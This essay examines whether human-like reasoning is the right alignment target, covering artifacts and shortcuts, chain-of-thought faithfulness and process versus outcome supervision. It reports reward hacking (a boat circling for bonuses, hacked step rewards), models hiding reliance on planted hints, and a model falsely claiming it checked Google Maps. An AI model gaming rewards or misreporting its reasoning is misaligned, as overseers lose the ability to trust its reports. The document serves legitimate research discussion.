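# Is human-like reasoning the right alignment target when human experts also exploit artifacts?

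## Artifacts, intended signals and what it means to match human reasoning

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. A model can give right answers for bad reasons, so researchers also examine its reasoning, often by comparing it with human reasoning. Developers train models on reasoning that people approve of, and they treat agreement with human experts as a sign that a model uses the right evidence. But experts also often reach the right answer by relying on accidental features of how a task was created.

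In the browser game GeoGuessr, players see an image from Google Street View and guess where it was taken. Suppose two players see the same country road and both answer India. One goes by the trees and the crops. The other notices the wide circular blur that hides the car at the bottom of the image, and remembers that this blur comes from the low-cost camera Google has mostly used in India. Both get the same score. Plonk It's *Beginner’s Guide to Geoguessr*, a players' manual, lists the blur under "coverage clues" and notes that a traveller to the country would never find such things there. On the blog of the software developer Willison (2025), a competitive player names India as the best example of a country one can recognise from the camera alone.

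Here the vegetation is the *intended signal*, the evidence a solver ought to use given the task's purpose. The blur is an *artifact*, a cue that predicts the answer only because of how somebody collected, wrote or recorded the material. A *proxy* is a cue that correlates with what matters and stands in for it, as when a reviewer judges a paper by the fame of its author. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that rests on an artifact or a proxy and fails when that cue stops predicting the answer. The second player's rule could fail this way. A later version of the Plonk It guide, which a player copied into the forum thread *How do I identify the camera and the car its on?*, reports that in summer 2025 Google released images from the same type of camera all over Europe. These images seldom turn up in the game because the people who build its maps prefer sharper pictures, so the rule still works for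 now.

Whether a cue is an artifact depends on what it is used for. The blur is evidence like any other for someone who just wants to win at GeoGuessr, but a skill built on camera cars doesn't help a journalist work out where a stranger took a phone picture.

### Shortcut learning in machines and animals

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder tests, such as use in the real world. They distinguish rules that solve only the training data from rules that also solve new test data from the same source. The second group includes both shortcuts and the intended solution, and only data that differ systematically from the training data can separate them.

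Their toy example is a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network could therefore classify them by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. It learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around. Nothing in the training data indicated that shape was the right rule. A more serious case is a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

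*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* notes that related problems are known in comparative psychology, education and linguistics, and suggests that shortcut learning may be common to all learning systems, including biological ones. Educational researchers use the term "surface learning" for cases such as a student who learns a chapter by rote, and who can then do very well on a multiple-choice exam but badly on anything more demanding. In the animal example, rats seemed to find their way through a maze by slight differences in colour, although rats have at best crude colour vision. They were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability when the experimenters controlled for the odour. The paper cites this story as a personal communication from the early 1990s, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence. The experiment is still the model for an *artifact-removed test*, which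 deletes or alters the suspect cue, or makes it uninformative, while keeping the intended signal.

Researchers have not settled on one formal definition of a shortcut feature, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) observes. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) offers a fairly clear one, which splits a predictor's input into a core part and a spurious part. Given the core part, the spurious part and the target are statistically dependent in the training distribution but independent in the deployment distribution, so the spurious part adds information only during training. A predictor that relies on it has learned a shortcut. What counts as spurious therefore depends on the predictor's purpose, which determines the deployment distribution. If the predictor will be used for more rounds of GeoGuessr with the same stock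 of images, the blur still carries information and is not spurious, but it is spurious if the predictor will be used on phone pictures.

### Four senses of "human-like"

A model can resemble people by giving the same answers, making the same errors, using the same cues or stating the same steps. Writers do not always say which they mean, and in practice a model can match people in one of these ways but not in another.

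Giving the same answers is the weakest sense in which a model can match human reasoning. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compared vision-language models, which take both images and text, with three top GeoGuessr players, including the reigning world champion. The players named the right country for 90 to 97 percent of locations, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 91 percent. We can learn little from these similar scores about how Gemini reached its answers. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular version of the paper on shortcut learning, gives the example of pigeons trained to classify breast cancer. One pigeon was 85 percent accurate, and four together matched expert radiologists at 99 percent, but few people would conclude that the pigeons understand pathology.

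Same errors is a stricter test, though it needs a correction for luck, because two solvers who are usually right will agree on most items anyway. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, make the correction as follows. If two solvers have accuracies *p* and *q*, the agreement to expect by chance (both right or both wrong) is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Error consistency is then

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

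If two observers each have an accuracy of 0.9, their expected agreement by chance is 0.82, so an observed agreement of 0.91 gives a κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, of only 0.5. In a comparison of sixteen image-recognition networks with people, κ was close to zero on line drawings and on images with conflicting cues. People agreed fairly well with each other, and networks agreed with each other even better.

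Today's language models look more human by this sort of measure. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), which used 160 items that asked for the best explanation of some facts, the share of models that solved an item correlated with the share of people who solved it (*r* = 0.668). Such a correlation may only mean that some items are hard for any solver. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) wrote short computer programs to reconstruct the rules that could explain wrong answers to abstract grid puzzles. The programs reproduced about half of the wrong answers they considered. In these, both people and models tended to oversimplify and to adopt rules that explained only part of what they had seen. One human answer fitted the rule "take the rightmost object" where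 the puzzle called for the least common one; the rule worked for the first two examples and failed on the third. Sharing such errors with people is hardly something to aim for. It also doesn't prove a shared method, since two sorting algorithms can return identical lists by different procedures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann therefore treat shared errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy.

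Finding out which cues a solver uses requires test cases in which the cues conflict. Researchers have tested this with pictures that combine the shape of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. People go by the shape and see a cat, while standard image networks of the time classified the pictures as elephants. Relying on the same cues as people comes nearest to what most people mean when they say that a model works for the right reasons. However, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* acknowledges that the human decision rule is not always the one we want, and gives medicine as a field where we may hope for something better.

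*GeoRC* measures whether a model states the same reasoning steps as human experts. The three players wrote 800 explanations of how they placed a photograph, and a language model scored how much other explanations overlapped with theirs, on a scale to 100. The experts averaged about 57 against one another. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, scored 44, and a text model that knew the location but never saw the picture scored 18. The model with the highest overlap was not the most accurate. GPT-4.1 named the right country 78 percent of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro did so 90 percent of the time with an overlap score of 40. The experts' explanations also include what Talreja and colleagues call "meta information", which covers the Street View car and the camera quality, so a model earns credit for citing the camera car wherever the expert cited it.

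### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

A *reasoning trace* is the series of written steps that a person or model gives on the way to an answer; for models, it is usually called a *chain of thought*. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's *plausibility*, which is how convincing it is to people, from its *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it describes what produced the answer. They argue that people who rate explanations can measure only plausibility, because anyone who could see the real process would not need the explanation. Their worst case is a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a convincing but unfaithful explanation of it. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation leaves something out.

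In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count a trace as faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined to guide the decision. It need not list every internal computation. The reasoning doesn't strictly have to be good either, because if a model reasoned badly, a faithful trace would show that.

Geolocation gives an example of the gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly placed one photograph in Ukraine and said it had confirmed the spot on Google Maps, although it had no access to tools. In a Georgia Tech article (2026), James Hays, a co-author of *GeoRC*, proposes that models generally recognise the country first, for many reasons at once, and then go "hunting for evidence to support that". This is a conjecture based on the models' output, as nobody in that study examined their internal workings.

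*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, followed the internal computations of the company's model Claude on small problems and compared them with what Claude wrote. In a separate experiment, Anthropic planted hints to the answer in exam questions, some of them false, and checked whether models that used a hint admitted it. Such a hint is an artifact because it points to the answer only through the way the question was written. Together, the two studies cover all four combinations of whether a model relies on an artifact or the intended signal and whether it reports this accurately.

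| | Reports it faithfully | Does not report it faithfully |
|---|---|---|
| **Relies on the intended signal** | Claude finds the square root of 0.64 by way of the square root of 64, and its written steps match | Claude adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit, then describes carrying the 1 |
| **Relies on an artifact** | A model takes its answer from a planted hint and mentions the hint | A model takes its answer from a planted hint and writes a derivation that leaves the hint out |

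A model's explanation of its reasoning can be acceptable to a teacher and still be false. Claude said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but it used a different method. Barez and colleagues class this hidden method as a "latent shortcut", though it is not a shortcut as defined above, because the model does work from the two numbers in the question. Claude also gave its explanation when asked afterwards, so this example is weaker evidence about the steps a model writes before it answers.

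As the bottom row shows, a model can acknowledge using an artifact. In Anthropic's experiment with two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 percent of the time. The rate seems to depend heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a logic-puzzle experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. Planted hints are contrived, and Barez and colleagues relay a warning that tests of this type can overstate unfaithfulness. The GeoGuessr player who says "I knew it from the blur" also belongs at the bottom left, because the player honestly reports a shortcut. A reader who grades reasoning by how proper it sounds would fail that player and pass both cells on the right.

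*Outcome supervision* rewards only the final answer, so a model that names the right country earns the same reward whether it relied on the crops or the blur. *Process supervision* rewards the individual steps of the reasoning. People score the steps themselves, or a *process reward model* learns to score them from people's labels on individual steps.

People who ask for human-like reasoning may mean any of three standards. Under the *approval standard*, a model should reason in steps that people check and approve. Under the *parity standard*, a model only has to match what human experts achieve. Under the *validity standard*, a model should rely on the intended signal and report its reasons faithfully, whether or not its reasoning resembles people's.

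## The case for rewarding reasoning that people approve

The approval standard became a concrete training proposal in alignment research in 2022. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They note that the idea had already circulated in blog posts and cite one by Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant.

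### Why supervise the process

Ought's argument starts from why people trust a system. We trust a chess program because it wins. But someone who wants to know whether iron supplements would help them can't wait to see how the advice turned out for thousands of earlier readers, so they trust a review of the research because its author searched properly, picked out the relevant studies and weighed them sensibly. In many of the tasks where help would be most valuable, such as research and policy, evidence about outcomes also comes late, is expensive to collect or never arrives. Stuhlmüller and Byun therefore propose breaking long tasks into short ones that people can demonstrate and judge.

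Their other reason is safety. Developers can't write down everything they care about, so outcome supervision rewards a measurable proxy, and a capable enough system may find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the job. This is less likely if people understand what each part of the system does and have good arguments that it does it well. Sensible names for the parts don't guarantee that understanding. MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi, has a component that looks like a model of the game. But training adjusted all the components together to win, so this one need not represent the game in a way that anybody could follow.

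Uesato and colleagues make the worry about corrupted measurements more precise. An assistant rewarded for the total satisfaction its users report over many conversations can gain by nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action by itself, the assistant may still change its users' preferences, but the change no longer raises the reward for the action that caused it, so training doesn't push the assistant towards it. This only works if the raters judge the action itself. Uesato and colleagues point out that people who score intermediate steps may be judging them by how such steps tend to turn out, in which case the reward again depends on outcomes.

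*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study, calls process supervision "inherently safer" because it rewards good reasoning directly instead of using outcomes as a proxy for it. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), says the method trains a model to produce "a chain-of-thought that is endorsed by humans".

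Ought conceded that training a whole system on its results will almost always do better by any single measure, and that such systems had already beaten more structured ones in computer vision and language processing. There is also a case for spending scarce human attention on specifying outcomes better. A system's behaviour can sometimes be easier to predict from the result it was optimised for than a program's behaviour is from thousands of hand-written lines. So it mattered a great deal whether process supervision would reduce performance. Researchers call the performance given up for a safer method an alignment tax. OpenAI reported that in mathematics the tax was negative, meaning that process supervision also gave better results.

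### How process supervision works

Lightman and colleagues' procedure is still the standard example. They fine-tuned GPT-4 to write solutions with one step per line, and used the resulting model, the *generator*, to produce many solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Each line counted as a step.

People then labelled the steps. A step was neutral if it was correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and any calculations in it were easy to verify. It was positive if it also made progress towards the solution, and negative otherwise. In most of the data, labelling stopped at the first negative step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) explains the usual reason for this convention: later steps inherit the error, so it is unclear what it would mean for them to be correct. The researchers mainly gave their labellers solutions that their current reward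 model rated highly despite a wrong final answer, because the wrong answer showed that the reward model had missed a mistake.

The labels serve to train the process reward model. For each step *i* it outputs a probability *r*ᵢ that the step is correct, given the problem and all the steps before it. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training of language models, gives the usual loss for labels *y*ᵢ that are 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one:

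loss = −Σᵢ [ *y*ᵢ log *r*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *r*ᵢ) ]

If the model gives a step a score of 0.9, the step adds about 0.1 to the loss when people marked it correct and 2.3 when they marked it incorrect. Training lowers the total loss, so the model's scores move towards the labellers' judgments.

To compare whole solutions, the step scores must be combined into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which gives the reward model's estimate of the probability that every step is correct. Suppose one solution has steps scored 0.98, 0.95 and 0.60, and another has three steps scored 0.90. The products are 0.56 and 0.73, so the second solution ranks higher even though the first contains the two best steps. This is reasonable for mathematics, where one bad step invalidates a proof.

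Multiplying step scores also penalises longer solutions. Ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60, while three steps at 0.90 give 0.73. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) argue in *PSPO* that a model trained on such products will tend to write fewer steps. For a solution with *t* steps, they take the *t*-th root of the product, which brings the two scores back to 0.95 and 0.90 and reverses the ranking. One can also use the lowest step score instead of the product. Lightman and colleagues found that the choice hardly mattered, with accuracy between 77.4 and 78.2 percent whichever rule they used.

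Researchers can use the finished reward model for selection or reinforcement. In selection, known as *best-of-N*, the generator writes *N* solutions and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement, researchers use the scores to train the generator. Uesato and colleagues had their generator propose 96 candidates for each step, kept the one the reward model scored highest, and continued until the solution was complete. They then trained the generator on these solutions.

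### The experiments of 2022 and 2023

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested a language model with 70 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They counted wrong final answers, and they also had people look for mistakes in the reasoning behind correct ones. The second measure interested them for safety reasons, because checking only the final answer misses these mistakes. In one of their examples, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly answered 12, but its reasoning included the statement that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

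A model trained only on final answers got 23.5 percent of the problems wrong, and one trained to imitate human-written solutions got 22.3 percent wrong. Among correct answers, however, the answer-trained model made reasoning errors in 19.8 percent of cases and the imitating model in 11.4 percent. When a reward model chose among 96 solutions, the rate was 12.4 percent for the answer-trained model and 3.5 percent for the imitating model with a process reward model. The best system cut reasoning errors to 3.4 percent, from 14.0 percent in the best earlier work.

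That last figure is weaker evidence for human step labels than it appears. The system had first learned from human-written solutions, but its reward model was trained only on whether final answers were right. This reward model's scores still agreed with human labels on the steps 85 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the outcome labels it was trained on. The researchers suspect that recognising a sound step is easier to learn than working out the answer, and they warn that this may hold only for problems like these. The counts of reasoning errors were also noisy. The figure of 19.8 percent is an average over raters; it would be 7.9 percent if two raters had to agree on an error and 31.7 percent if one was enough. On algebra problems from a different dataset, every system got 60 to 70 percent of the answers wrong, and the kind of supervision made no visible difference.

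Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels than Uesato and colleagues. Uesato's team had just under 10,000 labels, while Lightman's dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Given 1,860 solutions to each problem, the process reward model picked one with the right answer for 78.2 percent of 500 test problems. It beat both a reward model trained on outcomes and a majority vote among the solutions, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent science exams and mathematics competitions, with 100 solutions each, it scored 72.9 percent, compared with 63.8 percent for the outcome-trained reward model and 61.3 percent for the majority vote.

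The two reward models had learned from different data, so the comparison wasn't quite fair. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment in which they varied only the kind of supervision, using their large process reward model in place of human labellers. Process supervision again gave better results. The researchers think Uesato and colleagues saw little difference in final answers because they had too few step labels.

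These models are now several generations old, so the percentages are of historical interest. The experiment's design matters more for the approval standard. Lightman and colleagues never used the reward model to train the generator, and they graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers. They showed that step labels make a reward model better at judging solutions. They expected that rewarding approved steps would also produce a model that reasons in approved ways, but they did not test this. The smaller and noisier study by Uesato and colleagues remains the best evidence for it in mathematics.

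### Step labels without people

Human step labels are expensive, and researchers soon looked for ways to do without them. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes Math-Shepherd, one of the successors to PRM800K, in which a model continues a solution many times from a given step and the step's label depends on whether the continuations reach the known answer. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) used a search procedure to produce more than 1.5 million step annotations without human labellers. More recent methods skip the continuations as well. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to judge each step and then predict whether the whole solution is right. The reward depends only on that prediction, in the hope that the model will have to check the steps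 properly to get it right.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, train a reward model to find the first error in a solution without using step labels or known answers. To score a possible error position, they put a plus sign after each earlier step and a minus sign after the step in question, then calculate the probability an ordinary language model assigns to those signs. If the model gives a plus sign a probability of 0.9 after the first step, 0.8 after the second and 0.3 after the third, then "the first error is in step three" scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50, while "there is no error" scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.22. They score several solutions together, which makes the judgments more reliable, and train the reward model to find the error positions that score best.

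The result located first errors up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the same language model used directly as a judge, and it chose among solutions about as well as reward models trained on labelled steps. But the scoring had its own shortcut, because the joint score could become very high when every solution in a batch had its error marked at the same position, regardless of where the errors were. The researchers had to correct for this.

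Meanwhile, many developers moved away from judging individual steps. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained largely with rewards for correct final answers. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from DeepSeek's report, lists the developers' reasons for abandoning process reward models early on: single steps are hard to define in general reasoning, intermediate steps are hard to check, and a learned step reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking". In reward hacking, a model exploits flaws in the reward to score well without doing what its developers want. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports the same problem with a learned reward for helpfulness, where performance on complex reasoning suffered.

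Lambert describes the approach that took over as a simple cycle of sampling several answers to many questions, adjusting the model towards the correct ones, and repeating. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answers, so nobody has to read the reasoning. Some developers add small rewards for keeping to a set format or staying in one language. These make the reasoning easier to read but don't depend on its quality.

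Others had similar trouble with step rewards. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trials of several ways to divide up the reasoning and several sources of reward, including language-model judges and checks of intermediate values. None gave a useful signal, and a reward that seemed plausible for linear algebra differed greatly from one for logical inference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that if a reward model favours steps that only look plausible, the trained model may "learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable".

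Step rewards may still work. When Gadetsky and colleagues trained a small mathematics model with their unsupervised reward, it was 4 percent more accurate than when trained with a reward for checked answers. Reward hacking also occurred less often than with a reward model trained on human labels, although it did not disappear. This success is awkward for the approval standard because no person had approved any of the steps.

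When a task's answers can't be checked automatically, developers still need some way to judge them. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) survey the options, including learned reward models, written scoring guides and language models as judges, and point out that the scores these methods produce are still proxies for what developers want. As tasks approach the limits of human expertise, human evaluators may need another model's help to find errors, so their approval would rest partly on that model's reasoning.

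### What a step label records

A high score from a process reward model can mean quite different things, depending on where the labels came from.

| Source of the labels | What a good label means |
|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | A person found no major mistake up to this step |
| Lightman and colleagues | A person found the step correct, reasonable and easy to verify; a positive label also requires progress |
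| Math-Shepherd | A model that continues from this step can reach the right answer |
| Gadetsky and colleagues | A language model finds it probable that the step is correct |

Math-Shepherd labels each step by whether the model reaches the correct answer from it, so the label is a form of outcome reward. A wrong step can get a good label if the model tends to recover from it. If an artifact reveals the answer, the model may reach that answer from almost any step, so the label is weak evidence of the step's quality.

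Human labels avoid this, but they don't record whether a person would have reasoned the same way. Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers the final answers but withheld the worked solutions, to avoid biasing them towards one route. Their reward model rightly preferred one solution that factors a polynomial using the Sophie Germain identity, which rewrites *a*⁴ + 4*b*⁴ as a product. The generator solved this problem in fewer than one in twenty attempts. Many people would never think of the identity, but anyone can confirm it by multiplying out the brackets. People can therefore approve of reasoning that is not very human-like.

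A label also does not show that the step had anything to do with the answer. Labellers see only text, and Uesato and colleagues caution that the text need not represent the model's internal reasoning, most of which happens in the network's activations. Labellers would have given every line of Claude's false account of carrying the 1 a positive label. A process reward model trained on such labels learns which steps people accept. Rewarding those steps may remove a shortcut or only keep it out of the text, depending on how the model responds to training.

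Even judging the text correctly can be hard. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that both bags end up as they began. The generator reasoned that five colours give five favourable cases out of thirty. There are ten, because after Alice's move Bob has two balls of the colour he needs to return. The reward model of Lightman and colleagues accepted the mistake, which they say looks reasonable on the surface.

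### Inside and outside mathematics

In the example of the two bags, listing all thirty cases and counting them shows that the reward model was wrong. This check doesn't depend on how mathematicians usually think or what they find convincing, and a labeller who made the same mistake would be just as wrong. The case for rewarding approved reasoning is strongest in mathematics because human approval can be checked there against something other than human habit.

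But process supervision is also least needed in mathematics. Uesato and colleagues observe that incorrect reasoning there usually leads to a wrong final answer, so rewarding right answers already favours sound steps. In other tasks, bad behaviour can produce good results, as when users report being satisfied with an assistant that manipulates them. Process supervision would be more useful in such cases, but people would have to judge steps that they cannot test independently. They would also need to understand the task well enough. A developer can optimise a computer chip's layout by measuring its area and power consumption, but judging each design decision takes an expert in chip layout.

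Written criteria help to some extent. *FaithMed* (2026) trains medical models with step rewards based on five parts of evidence-based medicine: asking the question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it and assessing the result. A search step counts towards acquiring evidence, and once the search has found something, the next step counts towards appraising and applying it. This at least ties the judgment to evidence that others can look up. Whether an appraisal is good still depends on the profession's standards.

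Suppose a strong GeoGuessr player is labelling steps of geolocation reasoning, and one step is "the blur at the bottom of the image points to India". The step could well get a positive label under the definitions used for PRM800K, because it is correct, it is reasonable in the context of the game, and it makes progress. Those definitions don't cover whether the evidence is the kind the task was meant to test. Mathematics hardly needs that criterion, since a valid derivation is the intended signal. A labeller who relies on an artifact will tend to approve of others using it, perhaps without knowing it, and a reward model trained on the labels will learn to score it highly.

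Some researchers treat resemblance to human reasons as the goal itself. In *Beyond Labels*, Kabir, Sultan and colleagues (2024) took 5,000 short statements about everyday conduct, each labelled ethical or unethical, and had twelve annotators write reasons for the labels. They trained each of two language models in two ways, on the labels alone and on the labels with the reasons. Five raters then judged whether the models' reasons for new statements were well-structured and similar to human reasoning. The researchers call the share that failed the "misalignment rate". For Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, the rate was 52.0 percent before this training, 38.4 percent after training on labels alone and 9.4 percent after training on labels and reasons.

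Training on reasons also improved the model's verdicts. It classified 89.4 percent of the test statements correctly, compared with 62.8 percent when trained on labels alone. On a separate dataset of hate speech, for which it had seen no human reasons, its accuracy rose from 54.1 to 78.8 percent. So the model probably learned something useful from the human reasons beyond a style of explanation.

The misalignment rate, however, measures plausibility. It would count a sound moral argument as misaligned if the raters found it unfamiliar, and a poor one as aligned if it was common. No calculation could show which argument is right, as one can for Alice and Bob. As an example of the better, more human-like reasons that its method produces, the paper gives the trained model's response to a statement about being entitled to eat in a swimming pool. The model called this unethical because the pool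 is for swimming and anyone who wants to eat should go to the kitchen. A person might well say that, but it supports a pool rule better than it supports a moral judgment.

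## The case for holding models to the standard experts meet

The approval standard assumes that people recognise good reasoning when they see it. The parity standard is based instead on the faults of human experts, who also take shortcuts and often can't say how they reached a judgment. We still consult them, so it can seem unfair to reject a model for the same faults. Philosophers have made this argument mostly in answer to two related complaints, that neural networks exploit their rewards and that nobody can see how they work, so applying it to artifacts and proxies is a further step.

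### Anthropofabulation

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, draws a lesson from experiments that compared people with chimpanzees. Some tested the humans on a caregiver's lap and the chimpanzees behind Plexiglas with a stranger. Buckner thinks researchers overlooked such differences because they assumed that human performance couldn't depend on that kind of support. He calls this bias *anthropofabulation*. It combines a habit of defining mental abilities by their human form with an exaggerated view of how well humans perform. The exaggeration comes from introspection and cultural tradition, which lead us to believe that we weigh evidence dispassionately and know our own motives. People would fail if measured against this picture, just as machines do.

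Reward hacking is the criticism of neural networks that comes closest to the problem of shortcuts. One network was rewarded for moving a simulated cheetah forward, and it learned to make the cheetah fall over and flop along on its back with its legs flailing. Another network, playing a boat-racing game, never finished the race because it could keep raising its score by steering in tight circles off the course and collecting bonus items.

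Buckner answers that people also exploit badly designed environments. In the video game Fallout 4, players can gain a little experience by building a statue and taking it apart again. Some did this for twelve hours straight, with tens of thousands of statues. We blame the design rather than concluding that these players misunderstood the game, and the designers change the rewards. Outside games, people chase credit scores, grade averages and the h-index, a measure of a researcher's output and citations, often at the expense of what these numbers were meant to track. Buckner suggests that a better environment may be the remedy for both people and networks.

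Buckner's human examples are a good reply to anyone who says that networks must work quite differently from human minds. They are a weaker defence of what the networks did, because they are all cases of something going wrong, and Buckner calls the behaviour a pathology. The player who built statues also knows what the game is about and could play it properly, while the boat program had learned only to go round in circles. Buckner allows that there may be good reasons to demand more of machines than of people, but does not pursue them, since the paper is about fair comparison.

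Fair comparison can also show that a strange cue is a good one. Researchers can alter a picture of a panda so slightly that people see no change, and a network will then label it a gibbon with 99 percent confidence. The features that make networks vulnerable to this trick apparently carry real information that people miss. Buckner cites experiments by Ilyas and colleagues in which networks trained only on such altered images did well on ordinary ones, and removing the features made performance on ordinary images worse. So a cue that no human expert would use isn't necessarily an artifact, though predicting well doesn't make it an intended signal either, as the metal token on the hospital X-rays shows. The parity standard can't help us tell artifacts from intended signals here, because experts don't use such cues and so there is no expert practice to compare.

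### Human reasons and machine reasons

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics of opaque algorithms hold them to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because these critics overestimate how transparent human decision-making is. They criticize, among others, a UK House of Lords committee, which held in a 2018 report that an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life should not be deployed unless it can explain its decisions fully and satisfactorily, even if this means a delay.

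Judges give reasons for their decisions, but these reasons don't describe the mental process that led to the decision, and they may leave out influences the judge is unaware of. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable, because the trial judge watched the witness give evidence. Nobody asks the judge to say exactly which gestures or hesitations made the difference.

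Zerilli and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett to say what an adequate explanation would be. Dennett distinguished between explaining behaviour by physics, by the design of the system's parts, and by beliefs and desires, which he called taking the intentional stance. If Mary stays in on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a home, those reasons are all the explanation we normally want, and a catalogue of her brain states wouldn't help. Zerilli and colleagues think that decisions about bail or loans call for the same kind of explanation, whoever makes them. For an algorithm, the nearest equivalent is a statement of which factors counted and how much. An insurer could tell a driver that her night trips counted against her, and that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than 10 percent of her driving had been at night.

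An explanation like this can expose a proxy only if the proxy is one of the listed factors, so it would not expose the pneumonia classifier's use of the metal token unless somebody had thought to list the token. A plausible explanation also need not be faithful. Buckner describes a system that Ehsan and colleagues built for the arcade game Frogger. They recorded the reasons people gave while playing, and trained the system to attach similar reasons to a network's moves. People preferred these reasons to more accurate accounts of the network's decisions, even though the reasons had played no part in its choices. A model could therefore match experts at explaining decisions just by learning to sound like them.

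Zerilli and colleagues want the standard for both people and machines to depend on what is at stake. They would require certification and regular performance checks for parole or medical screening, but certification alone might be enough for a system that recommends films. Although they defend parity, they think a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, because there is little point in adopting a machine that decides no better than a person. Buckner's paper mentions that AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, had already outperformed scientists who had spent their careers on the problem.

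### Why human decisions seem easier to understand

*The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) tested whether people overestimate their understanding of human decisions, in three experiments with about 400 participants each, recruited online. Participants read about a judge estimating whether a defendant will reoffend, a recruiter assessing video interviews, or a radiologist diagnosing arthritis from scans. For half of them, an algorithm did the job instead. All participants rated how well they understood the decision process, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Half gave the rating straight away, and the others first had to explain the process in detail and write "GAP" wherever they didn't know something.

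| Decision-maker | Average rating given straight away | Average rating given after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm in the judge's place | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm in the recruiter's place | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm in the radiologist's place | 3.17 | 2.61 |

People were at first much more confident that they understood the human than the algorithm, but their confidence about the human fell more when they had to explain. After explaining, they rated their understanding of the judge 2.1 points lower and their understanding of the algorithm 0.9 points lower. The gap between human and machine nearly closed for the judge but was still 0.8 points for the recruiter.

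Bonezzi and colleagues suspected that people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another person does it the same way. In a further experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge a defendant's risk, and others that people find it very hard. Those told it was easy lowered their rating of the judge by 1.38 points after trying to explain, compared with 0.48 points for the others. The same information made no reliable difference to the ratings of the algorithm. In another experiment, participants who first wrote about what made them different from a radiologist showed a much smaller illusion about the radiologist. Their ratings dropped by 0.36 points instead of 1.06. The algorithm's ratings again showed no such effect.

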